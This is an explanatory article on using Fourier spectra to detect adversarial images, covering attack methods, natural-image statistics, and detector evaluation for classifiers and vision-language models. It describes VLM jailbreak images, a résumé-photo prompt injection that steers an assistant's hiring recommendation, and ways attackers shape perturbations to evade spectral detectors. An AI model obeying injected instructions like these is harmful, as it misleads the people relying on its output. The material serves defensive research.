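# Detecting adversarial images from their Fourier spectrum without retraining the model

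## Fourier spectra, adversarial images and what "no retraining" means

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, often by amounts too small to notice, so that a computer vision model gives a wrong answer or one the attacker chose. The alteration, called an adversarial perturbation, is a grid of small numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, that the attacker computes and adds to the original. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in image classifiers in 2014, and attackers have since extended it to models that take both images and text.

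A defender can change the model or screen the images. The best-known way to change the model is adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial images so that it resists them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. A company running a large model that it did not build can rarely afford such training, and may not have the model's weights at all. Screening leaves the model unchanged and uses a detector to examine each incoming image and flag suspicious ones.

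One family of detectors uses the image's Fourier spectrum, which represents the same picture as a sum of waves. These detectors rely on the assumption that perturbations produce a spectral signature, a pattern in the spectrum that is more common in manipulated images than in clean ones. How useful they are depends on whether an attacker can remove that signature and still have the attack work.

### Small changes that add up

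Attacks are usually limited by a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. With brightness running from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to eight steps. The largest change to any pixel value is called the L∞ distance. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) discussed it along with the number of altered pixels (L0) and the ordinary Euclidean distance between the original and altered images (L2), and noted that none of the three matches human perception perfectly.

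Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used simple addition to explain why a change as small as eight steps out of 255 can matter to a model. Much of what a network does is multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. Suppose the attacker moves each of n inputs by ε, always in the direction that raises the sum. If the weights have average magnitude m, the sum grows by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255 the sum shifts by about 47. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If a coin toss decides the direction for each value, and every weight has magnitude 0.01, the typical shift is about 0.12. The damage therefore comes much more from the coordination of the changes than from their size, and a detector might be able to measure that coordination.

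### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every pixel value by ε in a single step, up or down according to which direction increases the model's error:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and L the loss, which measures the model's error. With ε = 0.007, this was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that the method was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest change that works.

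Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same step at a smaller size and, after each repetition, limits every pixel's total change to at most ε. The procedure doesn't favor smaller changes, so it generally uses most of the change that ε allows.

DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear, steps towards the nearest boundary between two classes, and repeats until the label changes. It stops there, which keeps the perturbation small. The Carlini-Wagner attack also looks for the smallest change, by minimising the size of the perturbation δ plus a penalty for failing to fool the model:

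$$\text{minimise}\quad \|\delta\|_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta)$$

The constant c sets the relative weight of the two. In one extreme case, Carlini and Wagner fooled the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is a standard test set of four attacks, two of them self-tuning versions of PGD. One of the four searches for the smallest change that works, but like the others, it succeeds only if the change is within a fixed limit, ε.

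DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner leave less for a detector to find than FGSM or PGD with a large ε, so a detection rate means little without the attack's name and budget.

Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at nearly the same loss. The resulting perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another and about as far apart as random points within the budget. An attacker therefore has many candidates to search through, although this does not establish that any of them has a spectrum like a clean image's.

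### Attacks on vision-language models

A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so an attacker has far more outputs to aim for. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* extends attacks on classifiers to VLMs. It gives PaliGemma 2, an open VLM, a photograph of a red traffic light and asks whether to stop or go. The model answers "stop" for the unaltered picture. With full access to the model, twenty steps of PGD were enough to make it strongly favor "go". The same procedure could also produce "eject", which the designers of a driving system would probably not have planned for.

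*DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) divides malicious images for VLMs into two kinds according to who the attacker is. With a jailbreak image, the attacker is the user, who wants forbidden output and supplies a picture with a perturbation that gets the model past its safety training. With an image that carries hidden instructions (an indirect prompt injection), the user is the victim. In the paper's example, a job applicant hides an instruction to recommend the candidate in a résumé photo and uploads the file to an application database. When a human resources manager later asks a VLM-based assistant for a neutral summary, the assistant recommends an interview. A jailbreaker can usually try again after a refusal, but the applicant may get only one upload and never see the output.

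A jailbreak in the news in 2026 shows what such attacks achieve and how loosely people use the word "imperceptible". *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) described JaiLIP, a method from Florida International University whose altered pictures nearly doubled the number of harmful responses in tests. Mia and Amini (2025) reported the measurements in *JaiLIP*, after attacking BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, two open models from 2023. They gave BLIP-2 text prompts chosen to invite toxic replies, along with a picture. An automatic toxicity rater flagged 33.7% of its replies with an ordinary picture and 69.2% with the JaiLIP picture. On MiniGPT-4, the share rose from 28.0% to 66.4%.

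The altered picture for BLIP-2 differed substantially from its original, scoring 0.474 on structural similarity, where identical images score 1, although Zimmerman called the changes microscopic. PGD with a budget of 16/255 left the picture closer to the original, at 0.598, and raised the share of replies flagged to 62.8%. Quadrupling that budget cut the similarity to 0.131 but did not help the attacker, with 61.5% of replies flagged. Much of the change in the noisier pictures was evidently unnecessary to the attack, and a detector that catches those pictures may be detecting the unnecessary change.

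### The Fourier transform of an image

The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform takes a grid of pixel values and returns a grid of the same size, in which each entry gives the strength and position of one wave. For an image with H rows and W columns, where I(x, y) is the brightness in row x and column y,

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{x=0}^{H-1}\sum_{y=0}^{W-1} I(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{ux}{H}+\frac{vy}{W}\right)}$$

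The pair (u, v) names a wave that completes u cycles down the image and v cycles across it. The formula multiplies the image by that wave, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products, so a large total means that the image contains a lot of that wave. Each F(u, v) is a complex number with two parts of interest:

$$|F| = \sqrt{\mathrm{Re}(F)^2+\mathrm{Im}(F)^2},\qquad \phi = \arctan\frac{\mathrm{Im}(F)}{\mathrm{Re}(F)}$$

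The magnitude |F| is the strength of the wave. The phase φ is an angle that determines where the wave's crests fall, and its quadrant depends on the signs of the real and imaginary parts of F. *SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021), which detects attacks against image classifiers, applies the transform separately to each of the three channels of a colour image.

A four-pixel image is small enough to do by hand. Let the top row be 9, 7 and the bottom row 5, 3. With only two rows and two columns, every wave factor is +1 or −1, and the transform reduces to sums and differences:

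- F(0,0) = 9 + 7 + 5 + 3 = 24, which is four times the average brightness
- F(0,1) = 9 − 7 + 5 − 3 = 4, the left column minus the right
- F(1,0) = 9 + 7 − 5 − 3 = 8, the top row minus the bottom
- F(1,1) = 9 − 7 − 5 + 3 = 0, the amount of checkerboard, the finest pattern this image can hold

Swapping the two columns turns F(0,1) into −4. Its magnitude is still 4, but its phase has gone from 0 to π because the same wave has shifted sideways.

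The raw formula puts the lowest frequency, F(0,0), in the corner of the grid. For display and for most detectors, researchers shift it to the middle, as *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) does throughout. Frequency then increases with distance from the centre. Low frequencies, near the middle, carry broad shapes and gradual shading, and high frequencies, towards the edges, carry fine detail. Because pixel values are real numbers, the two halves of the centred spectrum mirror each other in magnitude.

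Parseval's theorem ties the two grids together. The energy of an image, meaning the sum of its squared pixel values, equals the energy of its spectrum up to a constant:

$$\sum_{x,y} |I(x,y)|^2=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}|F(u,v)|^2$$

In the example, the squared pixel values sum to 81 + 49 + 25 + 9 = 164, and the squared Fourier magnitudes, divided by the number of pixels, sum to (576 + 16 + 64 + 0)/4 = 164.

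Suppose an attacker with a budget of 1 adds +1, −1 to the top row and −1, +1 to the bottom, which forms a checkerboard. The image becomes 10, 6 and 4, 4, and only F(1,1) changes, from 0 to 4. If the attacker instead adds +1 to every pixel, only F(0,0) changes, from 24 to 28. Both perturbations stay within the budget and have an energy of 4. The checkerboard is easier to see in the spectrum because it changes a coefficient that was 0, while the brightening changes one that was already large.

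The Fourier transform is linear, so the spectrum of an adversarial image is the spectrum of the clean image plus the spectrum of the perturbation. By Parseval's theorem, the perturbation's energy must appear in its spectrum, but the theorem does not restrict it to particular frequencies. The detector receives only the sum, with no clean original to subtract, so it must rely on assumptions about what a clean spectrum looks like.

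### What clean images look like in the spectrum

That expectation has a long history. Ruderman (1994), in *The statistics of natural images*, traced it to a 1957 paper by Deriugin on television signals, which several groups rediscovered in 1978 and 1987. The regularity is that power, the squared magnitude, falls with frequency f roughly as

$$P(f)\propto \frac{1}{f^{\alpha}},\qquad \alpha\approx 2$$

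*Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells* (Field, 1987) was one of the rediscoveries. Field photographed six scenes without buildings or roads in England and Greece, digitised the negatives at 256 by 256 pixels and corrected for camera blur. In all six, magnitude fell roughly as 1/f, so power fell roughly as 1/f². Field also gave a reason to expect this. The number of coefficients between frequency f and 2f grows as f², so a 1/f² fall in power puts equal energy into every doubling of frequency, and a scene with that property has the same statistics from near or far.

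A rough calculation shows why fine detail is the natural place to start looking for adversarial perturbations. Take a 256 by 256 image that follows the law exactly. The band from 1 to 2 cycles per picture contains about 9 coefficients and the band from 64 to 128 about 38,600, yet both hold the same energy, so each coefficient in the fine band has about 1/4,096 of the power of one in the coarse band. Yin and colleagues observed that random noise spreads its energy evenly across all frequencies. Suppose the image has a typical contrast (a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1) and the noise moves each pixel by 8/255 at random. The noise then has about a tenth of the image's energy in the finest band, but only about one part in 40,000 in the coarsest. Real perturbations are not random noise, so where their energy falls has to be measured.

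The weak point is that α ≈ 2 describes an average. Field already named a field of grass and the night sky as likely exceptions. Ruderman measured an exponent of 1.81 in New Jersey woodland and about 2.3 in beach pictures. Van der Schaaf (1998), in *Natural image statistics and visual processing*, examined a much larger set and found that both the total power and its dependence on frequency vary considerably from image to image. A recent set of scene measurements, in *Photoreceptor-specific scene statistics reveal melanopic structure in natural environments* (2026), includes two extremes: in one scene the magnitude falls with a slope of only −0.20, in another with −1.74. Doubled to give power, those are exponents of about 0.4 and 3.5. (The figures are for light as the pigment melanopsin in the human eye registers it, so they need not carry over exactly to camera pixels.)

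Another problem is that the high frequencies, where a perturbation would be easiest to see, are also the part of the spectrum that depends most on the camera and the software. *Multiscale relevance of natural images* (2023) divided one photograph from the Okavango Delta into fifteen patches and found an exponent of 2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies. At high frequencies, camera calibration, optical blur and later processing determined the shape of the spectrum, whatever the patch showed.

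### Three meanings of "without retraining"

The claim that a detector needs no retraining can mean quite different things, depending on how much attack data the defender must collect beforehand.

"No retraining" sometimes applies only to the protected model. Harder and colleagues leave the classifier under attack unchanged, but they train a detector, a logistic regression, on the Fourier spectra of clean and attacked images. They had about 8,000 pairs of these images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and used four fifths of them for fitting and validation. They trained a separate detector for each attack method, so the defender here needs thousands of examples of the attack to be detected.

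A strictly training-free detector has no fitted classifier. It computes a score from a fixed formula and compares it with a threshold. The defender can set the threshold using only clean images, for instance at the value that only 5% of them exceed. In principle, the detector therefore needs no attack examples, though whoever chose the formula will usually have looked at some attacked images first. The Fourier half of the system in *DE-FIVE* uses a fixed score of this type.

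The other half of *DE-FIVE* falls between these, because it needs a few known malicious images as a reference. It averages the visual encoder's internal responses to those images, between 4 and 32 in the experiments, and measures how closely the response to a new image matches that average. Zhong and colleagues describe the whole system as training-free, which is fair in that nobody fits a classifier, but the detector still depends on the attacks that produced the reference images.

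Detectors also differ in how much access to the model they need. A black-box detector needs only the image, not the protected model, so it can screen inputs to a commercial service. A white-box detector also uses the model's internal activations. In *DE-FIVE*, the Fourier score is black-box and the comparison with reference images is white-box.

### Measuring a detector

Recall is the share of manipulated images that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. Moving the detector's threshold to improve one generally worsens the other. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random manipulated image scores higher than a random clean one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

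Suppose four clean images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four manipulated ones score 4, 5, 7 and 8. A threshold of 3.5 gives a recall of 100% and a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising it to 6.5 removes the false positive but halves the recall. The manipulated image scores higher in fourteen of the sixteen pairs of one clean and one manipulated image, so the AUROC is 87.5% at either threshold. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still produce too many false positives at the recall its users need.

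Unlike these figures, plain accuracy depends on how common attacks are. Harder and colleagues measured accuracy on a set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a mix that no real service receives.

All of them depend on how the attacker behaved. A static attacker ignores the detector and attacks only the model, for example with PGD. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the image to pass it, for example by adding the detector's score to the loss the attack minimises. Recall against static attackers is the most a defender can count on once the detector is public.

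## Where a perturbation's energy falls in the spectrum

The spectrum of an attacked image is the clean image's spectrum plus the perturbation's:

$$F(x+\delta)=F(x)+F(\delta)$$

Most spectral detectors work with magnitude or power, though, and power does not add so simply. Squaring the magnitude of the sum gives, at each frequency,

$$|F(x+\delta)|^2=|F(x)|^2+|F(\delta)|^2+2\,|F(x)|\,|F(\delta)|\cos\theta$$

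θ is the phase difference between the image's wave and the perturbation's wave. If their crests coincide, cos θ is 1 and the power rises by more than the perturbation's own power. If the crests of one fall on the troughs of the other, cos θ is −1 and the waves partly cancel.

When an attacker ignores the image's phases, every θ is equally likely, so the last term (the cross term) averages to zero. The expected power in each band then rises by the perturbation's power in that band. An attacker who uses the phases can make the power fall instead.

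The four-pixel image from the previous section, with 9, 7 above 5, 3, shows both cases. Its F(0,1), the left column minus the right, is 4, so the power there is 16. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most 1. Brightening the left column and darkening the right raises F(0,1) to 8 and the power to 64. Darkening the left column and brightening the right gives 8, 8 above 4, 4, and the power at that frequency drops to 0. The average of 64 and 0 is 32, which is the image's 16 plus the perturbation's 16. This matches the formula when the cross term averages out.

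Cancellation has a limit. If the perturbation's wave is more than twice as strong as the image's, the power rises whatever the phase.

### Random noise on a textured image and a smooth one

Take a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels with a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the attacker moves each pixel up or down by ε = 8/255 at random. Write N for the width, 224. The expected power of the noise is the same at every frequency:

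$$N^2\varepsilon^2 = 50{,}176 \times 0.000984 \approx 49.4$$

The image's power depends on how fast it falls with frequency. By Parseval's theorem, the squared magnitudes of all its coefficients except F(0,0) sum to N⁴σ², or about 157.4 million. If power follows 1/f^α exactly, a coefficient at frequency f has

$$|F(f)|^2=\frac{N^4\sigma^2}{S_\alpha f^{\alpha}}$$

where S_α is the sum of 1/f^α over those same coefficients. Adding up the grid gives S₂ ≈ 32.9 and S₃ ≈ 8.98. At f = 112, the finest wave that can run straight across the image, a textured picture with α = 2 has a power of 157.4 million/(32.9 × 112²) ≈ 381. A smooth one with α = 3 has 157.4 million/(8.98 × 112³) ≈ 12.5.

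| Expected power at frequency 112 | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textured image (α = 2) | 381 | 384 | 430 |
| Smooth image (α = 3) | 12.5 | 15.6 | 61.9 |

At the larger budget, the textured image's power at this frequency rises by 13%, while the smooth image's rises to about five times its original value. At 2/255, the textured image's power rises by less than 1%. Even after the stronger attack, the smooth image has about one-sixth the power of the clean textured image, so any threshold low enough to flag the attacked smooth image would also flag the clean textured one.

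Variation between clean images limits detection here. A ring of coefficients at distance 112 from the centre has about 700 members, half of which are mirror copies of the other half. If their power scatters as it does in a random texture, the average over the ring has an error of only about 5%, so a 13% rise would be noticeable if the clean image's power were known. But the two clean images differ in power by a factor of 30.

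A better detector could estimate α from the image's own lower frequencies and check whether the highest frequencies have more energy than the power law predicts. This should work on the smooth image, where above a frequency of about 71 the noise is stronger than the picture and the spectrum stops falling. In the textured image, the noise would not become stronger than the picture until a frequency of about 311, well beyond the edge of the grid. The method also assumes that the power law continues into the finest frequencies, where the camera and its software affect the spectrum most.

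These figures leave out the cross term between the image and the perturbation, which can be larger than the perturbation's own power. Noise with 13% of the textured image's power has 36% of its magnitude. A perturbation of that strength would cut the power at that frequency by 59% if all its waves opposed the image's, and raise it by 85% if they all lined up.

### Measured perturbations on CIFAR-10

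Researchers have the clean original, so they can subtract it to isolate the perturbation. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) gives a typical method for analysing any change to a VLM's input image. The method converts both versions to greyscale, subtracts one from the other, takes the Fourier transform, squares the magnitudes, and averages over many images and over rings of equal frequency. The result depends only on the change, not on the model or the text prompt. Motion blur, for example, mostly alters high frequencies, JPEG compression alters the middle ones, and a shift in brightness alters the zero-frequency term, F(0,0).

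Studies that use this kind of method can still seem to disagree because "high-frequency" has several meanings. It may mean that most of the perturbation's energy is at high frequencies, that the perturbation is strong there compared with a clean image, or that those frequencies make the model fail. The first is nearly automatic. In a 224 by 224 spectrum, about 80% of the coefficients lie more than 56 cycles from the centre, so a perturbation whose energy is spread evenly across the spectrum has about 80% of it there.

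Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every 32-by-32-pixel test image in CIFAR-10 and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. Perturbations against a normally trained network had energy spread evenly over all frequencies. Their high-frequency energy was large only in comparison with natural images, which have little power at high frequencies. Perturbations against an adversarially trained network were concentrated at low frequencies, and their average spectrum resembled that of natural images.

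That second result is a problem for spectral detectors, because a defender who hardens a model by adversarial training may also push attackers towards perturbations whose spectra look ordinary. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, found the same low-frequency concentration when they attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their evidence comes from this one type of model, although their abstract describes the concentration as a property of adversarial data in general.

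Yin and colleagues also added a single wave of fixed strength to each image, measured the model's error rate, and repeated this for every frequency to form a heat map. The normally trained CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. However, the waves were strong. A norm of 4 over a channel of 32 by 32 pixels changes a typical value by about 32/255, four times the limit in most CIFAR-10 attacks. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, had made similar maps with a limit on the change to each pixel, from 10/255 for CIFAR-10 to 30/255 for pictures of digits.

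Yin and colleagues predicted from their heat maps that anyone who searched for errors at low frequencies would find them easily, and that removing high frequencies, as JPEG compression does, would not protect a model from a determined attacker. They also warned that a perturbation's statistics depend on how the attacker builds it, and that overlooking this had already led to many false claims of detection. This warning applies to everything in this section.

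### CIFAR-10 is not typical

Much of the early evidence came from CIFAR-10. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet, which contains full-sized photographs, and TinyImageNet, a reduced version at 64 by 64 pixels. They used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, to measure how strongly each frequency in a PGD perturbation affected the model's output.

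For normally trained CIFAR-10 models, the response was strongest at high frequencies, and adversarial training moved it towards low ones. For TinyImageNet and ImageNet, it was strongest at low to middle frequencies even before adversarial training. Maiya and colleagues found the same pattern with a different convolutional network and with an L2 budget instead of L∞. The pattern also held when they shrank the larger images and retrained, so image size does not explain the difference between datasets.

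Another of their experiments suggests a cause. They trained networks on images after randomly removing 90% of the content in the lowest quarter of the frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. A network can evidently learn to classify CIFAR-10 from fine detail alone, which makes fine detail a natural target for attacks.

Maiya and colleagues define "low" frequency broadly. They number the 64 patterns of a standard 8 by 8 cosine block from coarse to fine and count 0 to 32 as low. That range includes straight stripes at three quarters of the highest possible frequency, equivalent to 84 cycles across a 224-pixel image, which would count as high in many other studies. Maiya and colleagues' results rule out a universal concentration of perturbation energy in the very finest detail, but they do not show that attacks on ImageNet models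 consist of gradual shading.

### The sign step adds high frequencies

Part of a perturbation's high-frequency energy comes from the attack algorithm rather than the model. FGSM and the usual form of PGD keep only the sign of each gradient value. Maiya and colleagues point out that this operation is nonlinear and moves some low-frequency content into high frequencies.

Suppose the gradient is a single smooth wave with 10 cycles across the image. Taking the sign turns it into a square wave with sharp edges, +1 on the crests and −1 in the troughs. About 81% of the square wave's energy is at 10 cycles, 9% is at 30, 3% is at 50, and the rest is at higher multiples. A smooth photograph has little power at those higher frequencies, so the extra energy there could be the easiest part of the perturbation to detect.

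An attacker does not have to take the sign of the gradient. Under an L2 budget, the standard step scales the whole gradient by a single factor, so a gradient filtered to a frequency band stays in that band. Maiya and colleagues kept the sign step in their L∞ experiments for compatibility with AutoAttack, so even their "low-frequency" L∞ perturbations contained some high frequencies.

### Perturbations follow the model's own sensitivity

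The differences between datasets and between training methods have a common explanation. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, start from the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels, which is also the starting point of most attacks. They prove that the Fourier transform of this gradient (scaled so that it preserves energy) is the gradient with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients. Transforming it therefore shows how sensitive the model is to each wave. Writing G for the transformed gradient and r for distance from the centre, the Fourier sensitivity at frequency k is

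$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|G(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\geq 1}|G(u,v)|^2}$$

A model's sensitivity to the frequencies in ring k is the share of the gradient's power in that ring, averaged over 1,000 validation images. ImageNet models were sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, especially middle ones, and CIFAR-10 models were most sensitive to high ones. Models trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, were most sensitive to low frequencies, as were adversarially trained models on every dataset tested.

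A single L2 step is the gradient multiplied by a constant, so its power spectrum has the same shape as the model's sensitivity on that image. Repeated steps and the sign function make the match less exact, but Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the spectra of PGD perturbations still closely resembled the sensitivity of the models under attack.

Their ring totals are not directly comparable with Yin and colleagues' maps. A ring at distance k has about 2πk coefficients, so a model equally sensitive to every coefficient would produce a curve that rises towards high frequencies. The high-frequency peak in the ring totals and the even spread in the maps, both for CIFAR-10, may be partly the same finding in different units.

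Correlation alone can't separate the dataset's effect from the model's, so Krishnamachari and colleagues kept the data the same and changed the model by adding a training penalty for sensitivity outside a chosen frequency band. When they made networks sensitive to middle frequencies, PGD perturbations against those networks also had their power in the middle frequencies.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, did something similar by training networks on blurred images, so that the networks could not depend on fine detail. PGD perturbations against these networks shifted towards the low frequencies, and the averaged spectra for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet showed a square outline, the shape of the filter used in training. The attack was still effective on CIFAR-10, where the network trained on blurred images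 classified 92.03% of clean images correctly but only 0.05% of attacked ones, compared with 81.98% and 51.69% for an adversarially trained network.

They also filtered finished perturbations and added only the low or only the high frequencies to the clean images. The high frequencies did more damage on CIFAR-10, and the low frequencies did more on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but are divided into a hundred categories instead of ten, so the categories seem to matter as well as the images.

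A black-box detector is only partly independent of the model it protects. It runs without access to the model, but the attacker uses the model to craft the perturbation, so the model largely determines the perturbation's spectrum. A threshold that works for attacks on one network may be set on the wrong frequencies for attacks on another.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Most of the networks discussed so far are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, each covering a few pixels at a time. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and lets information pass between any two of them. Most current VLMs use a transformer to encode images, so it matters whether the older findings also hold for transformers.

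Two early comparisons suggested that spectral findings from convolutional networks would not carry over unchanged to vision transformers. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao and colleagues (2021) filtered PGD perturbations and found that transformers resisted the high-frequency part better than convolutional networks did. Adding convolutional blocks to a transformer removed some of this advantage. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) found that transformers rely more than convolutional networks on phase and low frequencies, which can make them more vulnerable to attacks on selected frequencies.

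Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, tested convolutional networks and vision transformers with four attacks on three sets of small images. They passed clean and attacked images through the same low-pass filter, which removes everything above a chosen frequency, and compared accuracy as they raised that cutoff. When the filter kept only low frequencies, convolutional networks did about equally well on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. As the cutoff rose, accuracy on the attacked images climbed to around 40%, then fell to zero once higher frequencies were included. For the transformers, the gap between clean and attacked accuracy was already 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies, and it grew quickly. Chen and colleagues concluded that attacks rely on middle and high frequencies against convolutional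 networks and on low and middle frequencies against transformers.

Four years earlier, Maiya and colleagues had objected to filtering experiments of this kind because the opposite test, removing low frequencies, can't be fair when those frequencies contain much of what identifies an object. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by combining some frequencies from the attacked image with the rest from its clean original, so that no band was empty. The middle and high frequencies were again the harmful ones for a normally trained ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies were for an adversarially trained one. They report this swap only for this convolutional network, so their conclusion about transformers still rests on filtering.

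Transformers are not always most sensitive to low frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a vision transformer trained on ImageNet was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while Inception v3, a convolutional network, was more sensitive to low ones. Architecture clearly makes a difference, but the training data and training method can matter just as much.

### The image encoders of vision-language models

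Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct measurements for VLMs in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*. They measured the energy of the attack gradient on ImageNet for four transformer image encoders from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Many VLMs reuse CLIP's image encoder. Middle and high frequencies held between 89.0% and 90.2% of this energy in three encoders and 94.8% in the fourth, a version for larger images that the open VLM LLaVA uses. They report the same trend for Qwen2.5-VL, whose developers trained their own image encoder.

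Those percentages are less striking than they look. Nie and colleagues do not give the boundary between low and middle frequencies alongside them, but their defence uses a filter of radius 40. A circle of that radius contains 10.0% of the coefficients in a 224 by 224 spectrum and 4.5% of those in a 336 by 336 one, the two image sizes involved. If that was the boundary, a gradient with its energy spread evenly across the spectrum would have 90.0% and 95.5% of it outside the circle, almost exactly what they measured. The gradient's spectrum would then be close to flat, like those of the perturbations Yin and colleagues studied on CIFAR-10 seven years earlier.

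Their experiments with restricted attacks are better evidence of a bias toward high frequencies. They confined PGD to one band at a time and measured how far CLIP's internal representation of the image moved. Perturbations below a frequency of about 30 moved it only slightly at small budgets, while those in higher bands moved it much further. A low-frequency attack needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack with 2/255. That is about eight times the allowed change per pixel and, for perturbations that use the whole budget, about 64 times the energy.

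Nie and colleagues also argue mathematically that low-frequency attacks must be inefficient, because the direction that increases the model's error opposes the direction that keeps the perturbation smooth. However, their derivation assumes that effective perturbations are mostly high-frequency. It explains how the conflict arises in a model with that bias, but measurements are still needed to establish the bias itself.

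The low-frequency attack was less efficient, but it matched the high-frequency one once its budget was large enough. VLMs can also change their answers after edits that were not designed to deceive them. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found that transformations that resample the image, such as rescaling, strengthen its low frequencies. Rescaling changed the answers of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small recent VLM, 7.9% of the time, but it also changes the size of everything in the picture, so the shift in frequencies may not be the cause.

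### How much of the high-frequency belief survives

Maiya and colleagues traced the belief that adversarial perturbations consist of fine detail to the fact that people cannot see them, which made the inference seem natural at the time. Blurring and JPEG compression stopped some early attacks, which appeared to confirm the belief. Most of those tests used CIFAR-10.

The belief accurately describes where standard attacks are easiest to notice. Chen and colleagues averaged the log magnitude spectra of 1,000 images and of their attacked versions, and found the largest relative increase at high frequencies. The increase was smaller, but still present, when the target was an adversarially trained model. A perturbation with equal energy at every frequency would produce this pattern, because images have little energy at high frequencies and the same added energy is a larger proportion of it. The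 increase also suggests that ordinary attacks do not happen to cancel the image's own waves. This evidence favours spectral detection, but it concerns averages over many images. The worked example above shows how easily the increase disappears in a single textured image.

Attacks do not require high-frequency perturbations. The effective frequencies depend on the dataset, architecture and training method, and networks that cannot use fine detail are still easy to fool with perturbations that lack it. The visibility of low-frequency perturbations varies. On CLIP, low-frequency attacks at 16/255 produced visible wavy patterns, whereas Maiya and colleagues, working with 4/255 on ImageNet and a much wider definition of "low", found that people could not see theirs. An attacker can also compromise between a very smooth perturbation and an unrestricted one, but neither study establishes how smooth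 the perturbation must be to match a clean image's spectrum.

Nie and colleagues tested an attack that, instead of adding a small pattern, changes the colours of the whole image through smooth adjustment curves, much as a photo editor does. It cut CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 63.9% to 2.2%, and the attack still worked after low-pass filtering.

An attacker can also write on the image. Wani and colleagues placed boxes of text on images and found that the text added energy across the whole spectrum. In Qwen3-VL-2B, boxes that named an answer changed the model's response 19.2% of the time, compared with 6.4% for boxes of the same shape with random characters and 4.3% for empty boxes. Random characters have much the same sharp strokes as words, so most of the difference between 19.2% and 6.4% comes from the meaning of the words, which the power spectrum does not measure.

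## Classifiers trained on image spectra

On average, attacked images have more energy at high frequencies than clean ones, but the difference can be hard to see in a single textured photograph. A classifier trained on enough examples of both can learn which combination of frequencies distinguishes them.

### SpectralDefense's input detector

Harder and colleagues built a simple detector of this kind as one half of SpectralDefense (the other half reads the network's internal activations). They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and took the test images that it classified correctly. They attacked each of these and kept the images on which the attack worked, together with the clean originals. This gave about 8,000 pairs. The detector then processes an image in four steps:

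1. It applies the Fourier transform to the red, green and blue channels separately, which gives three grids of 32 by 32 complex numbers.
2. It takes the magnitude of each number and discards the phase.
3. It writes the three grids out as a single list of 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 magnitudes.
4. It multiplies each magnitude by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability that the image is adversarial.

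The last step is logistic regression. With m_j for the magnitudes, w_j for their weights and b for a constant, the probability is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(b+\sum_j w_j m_j\right)}}$$

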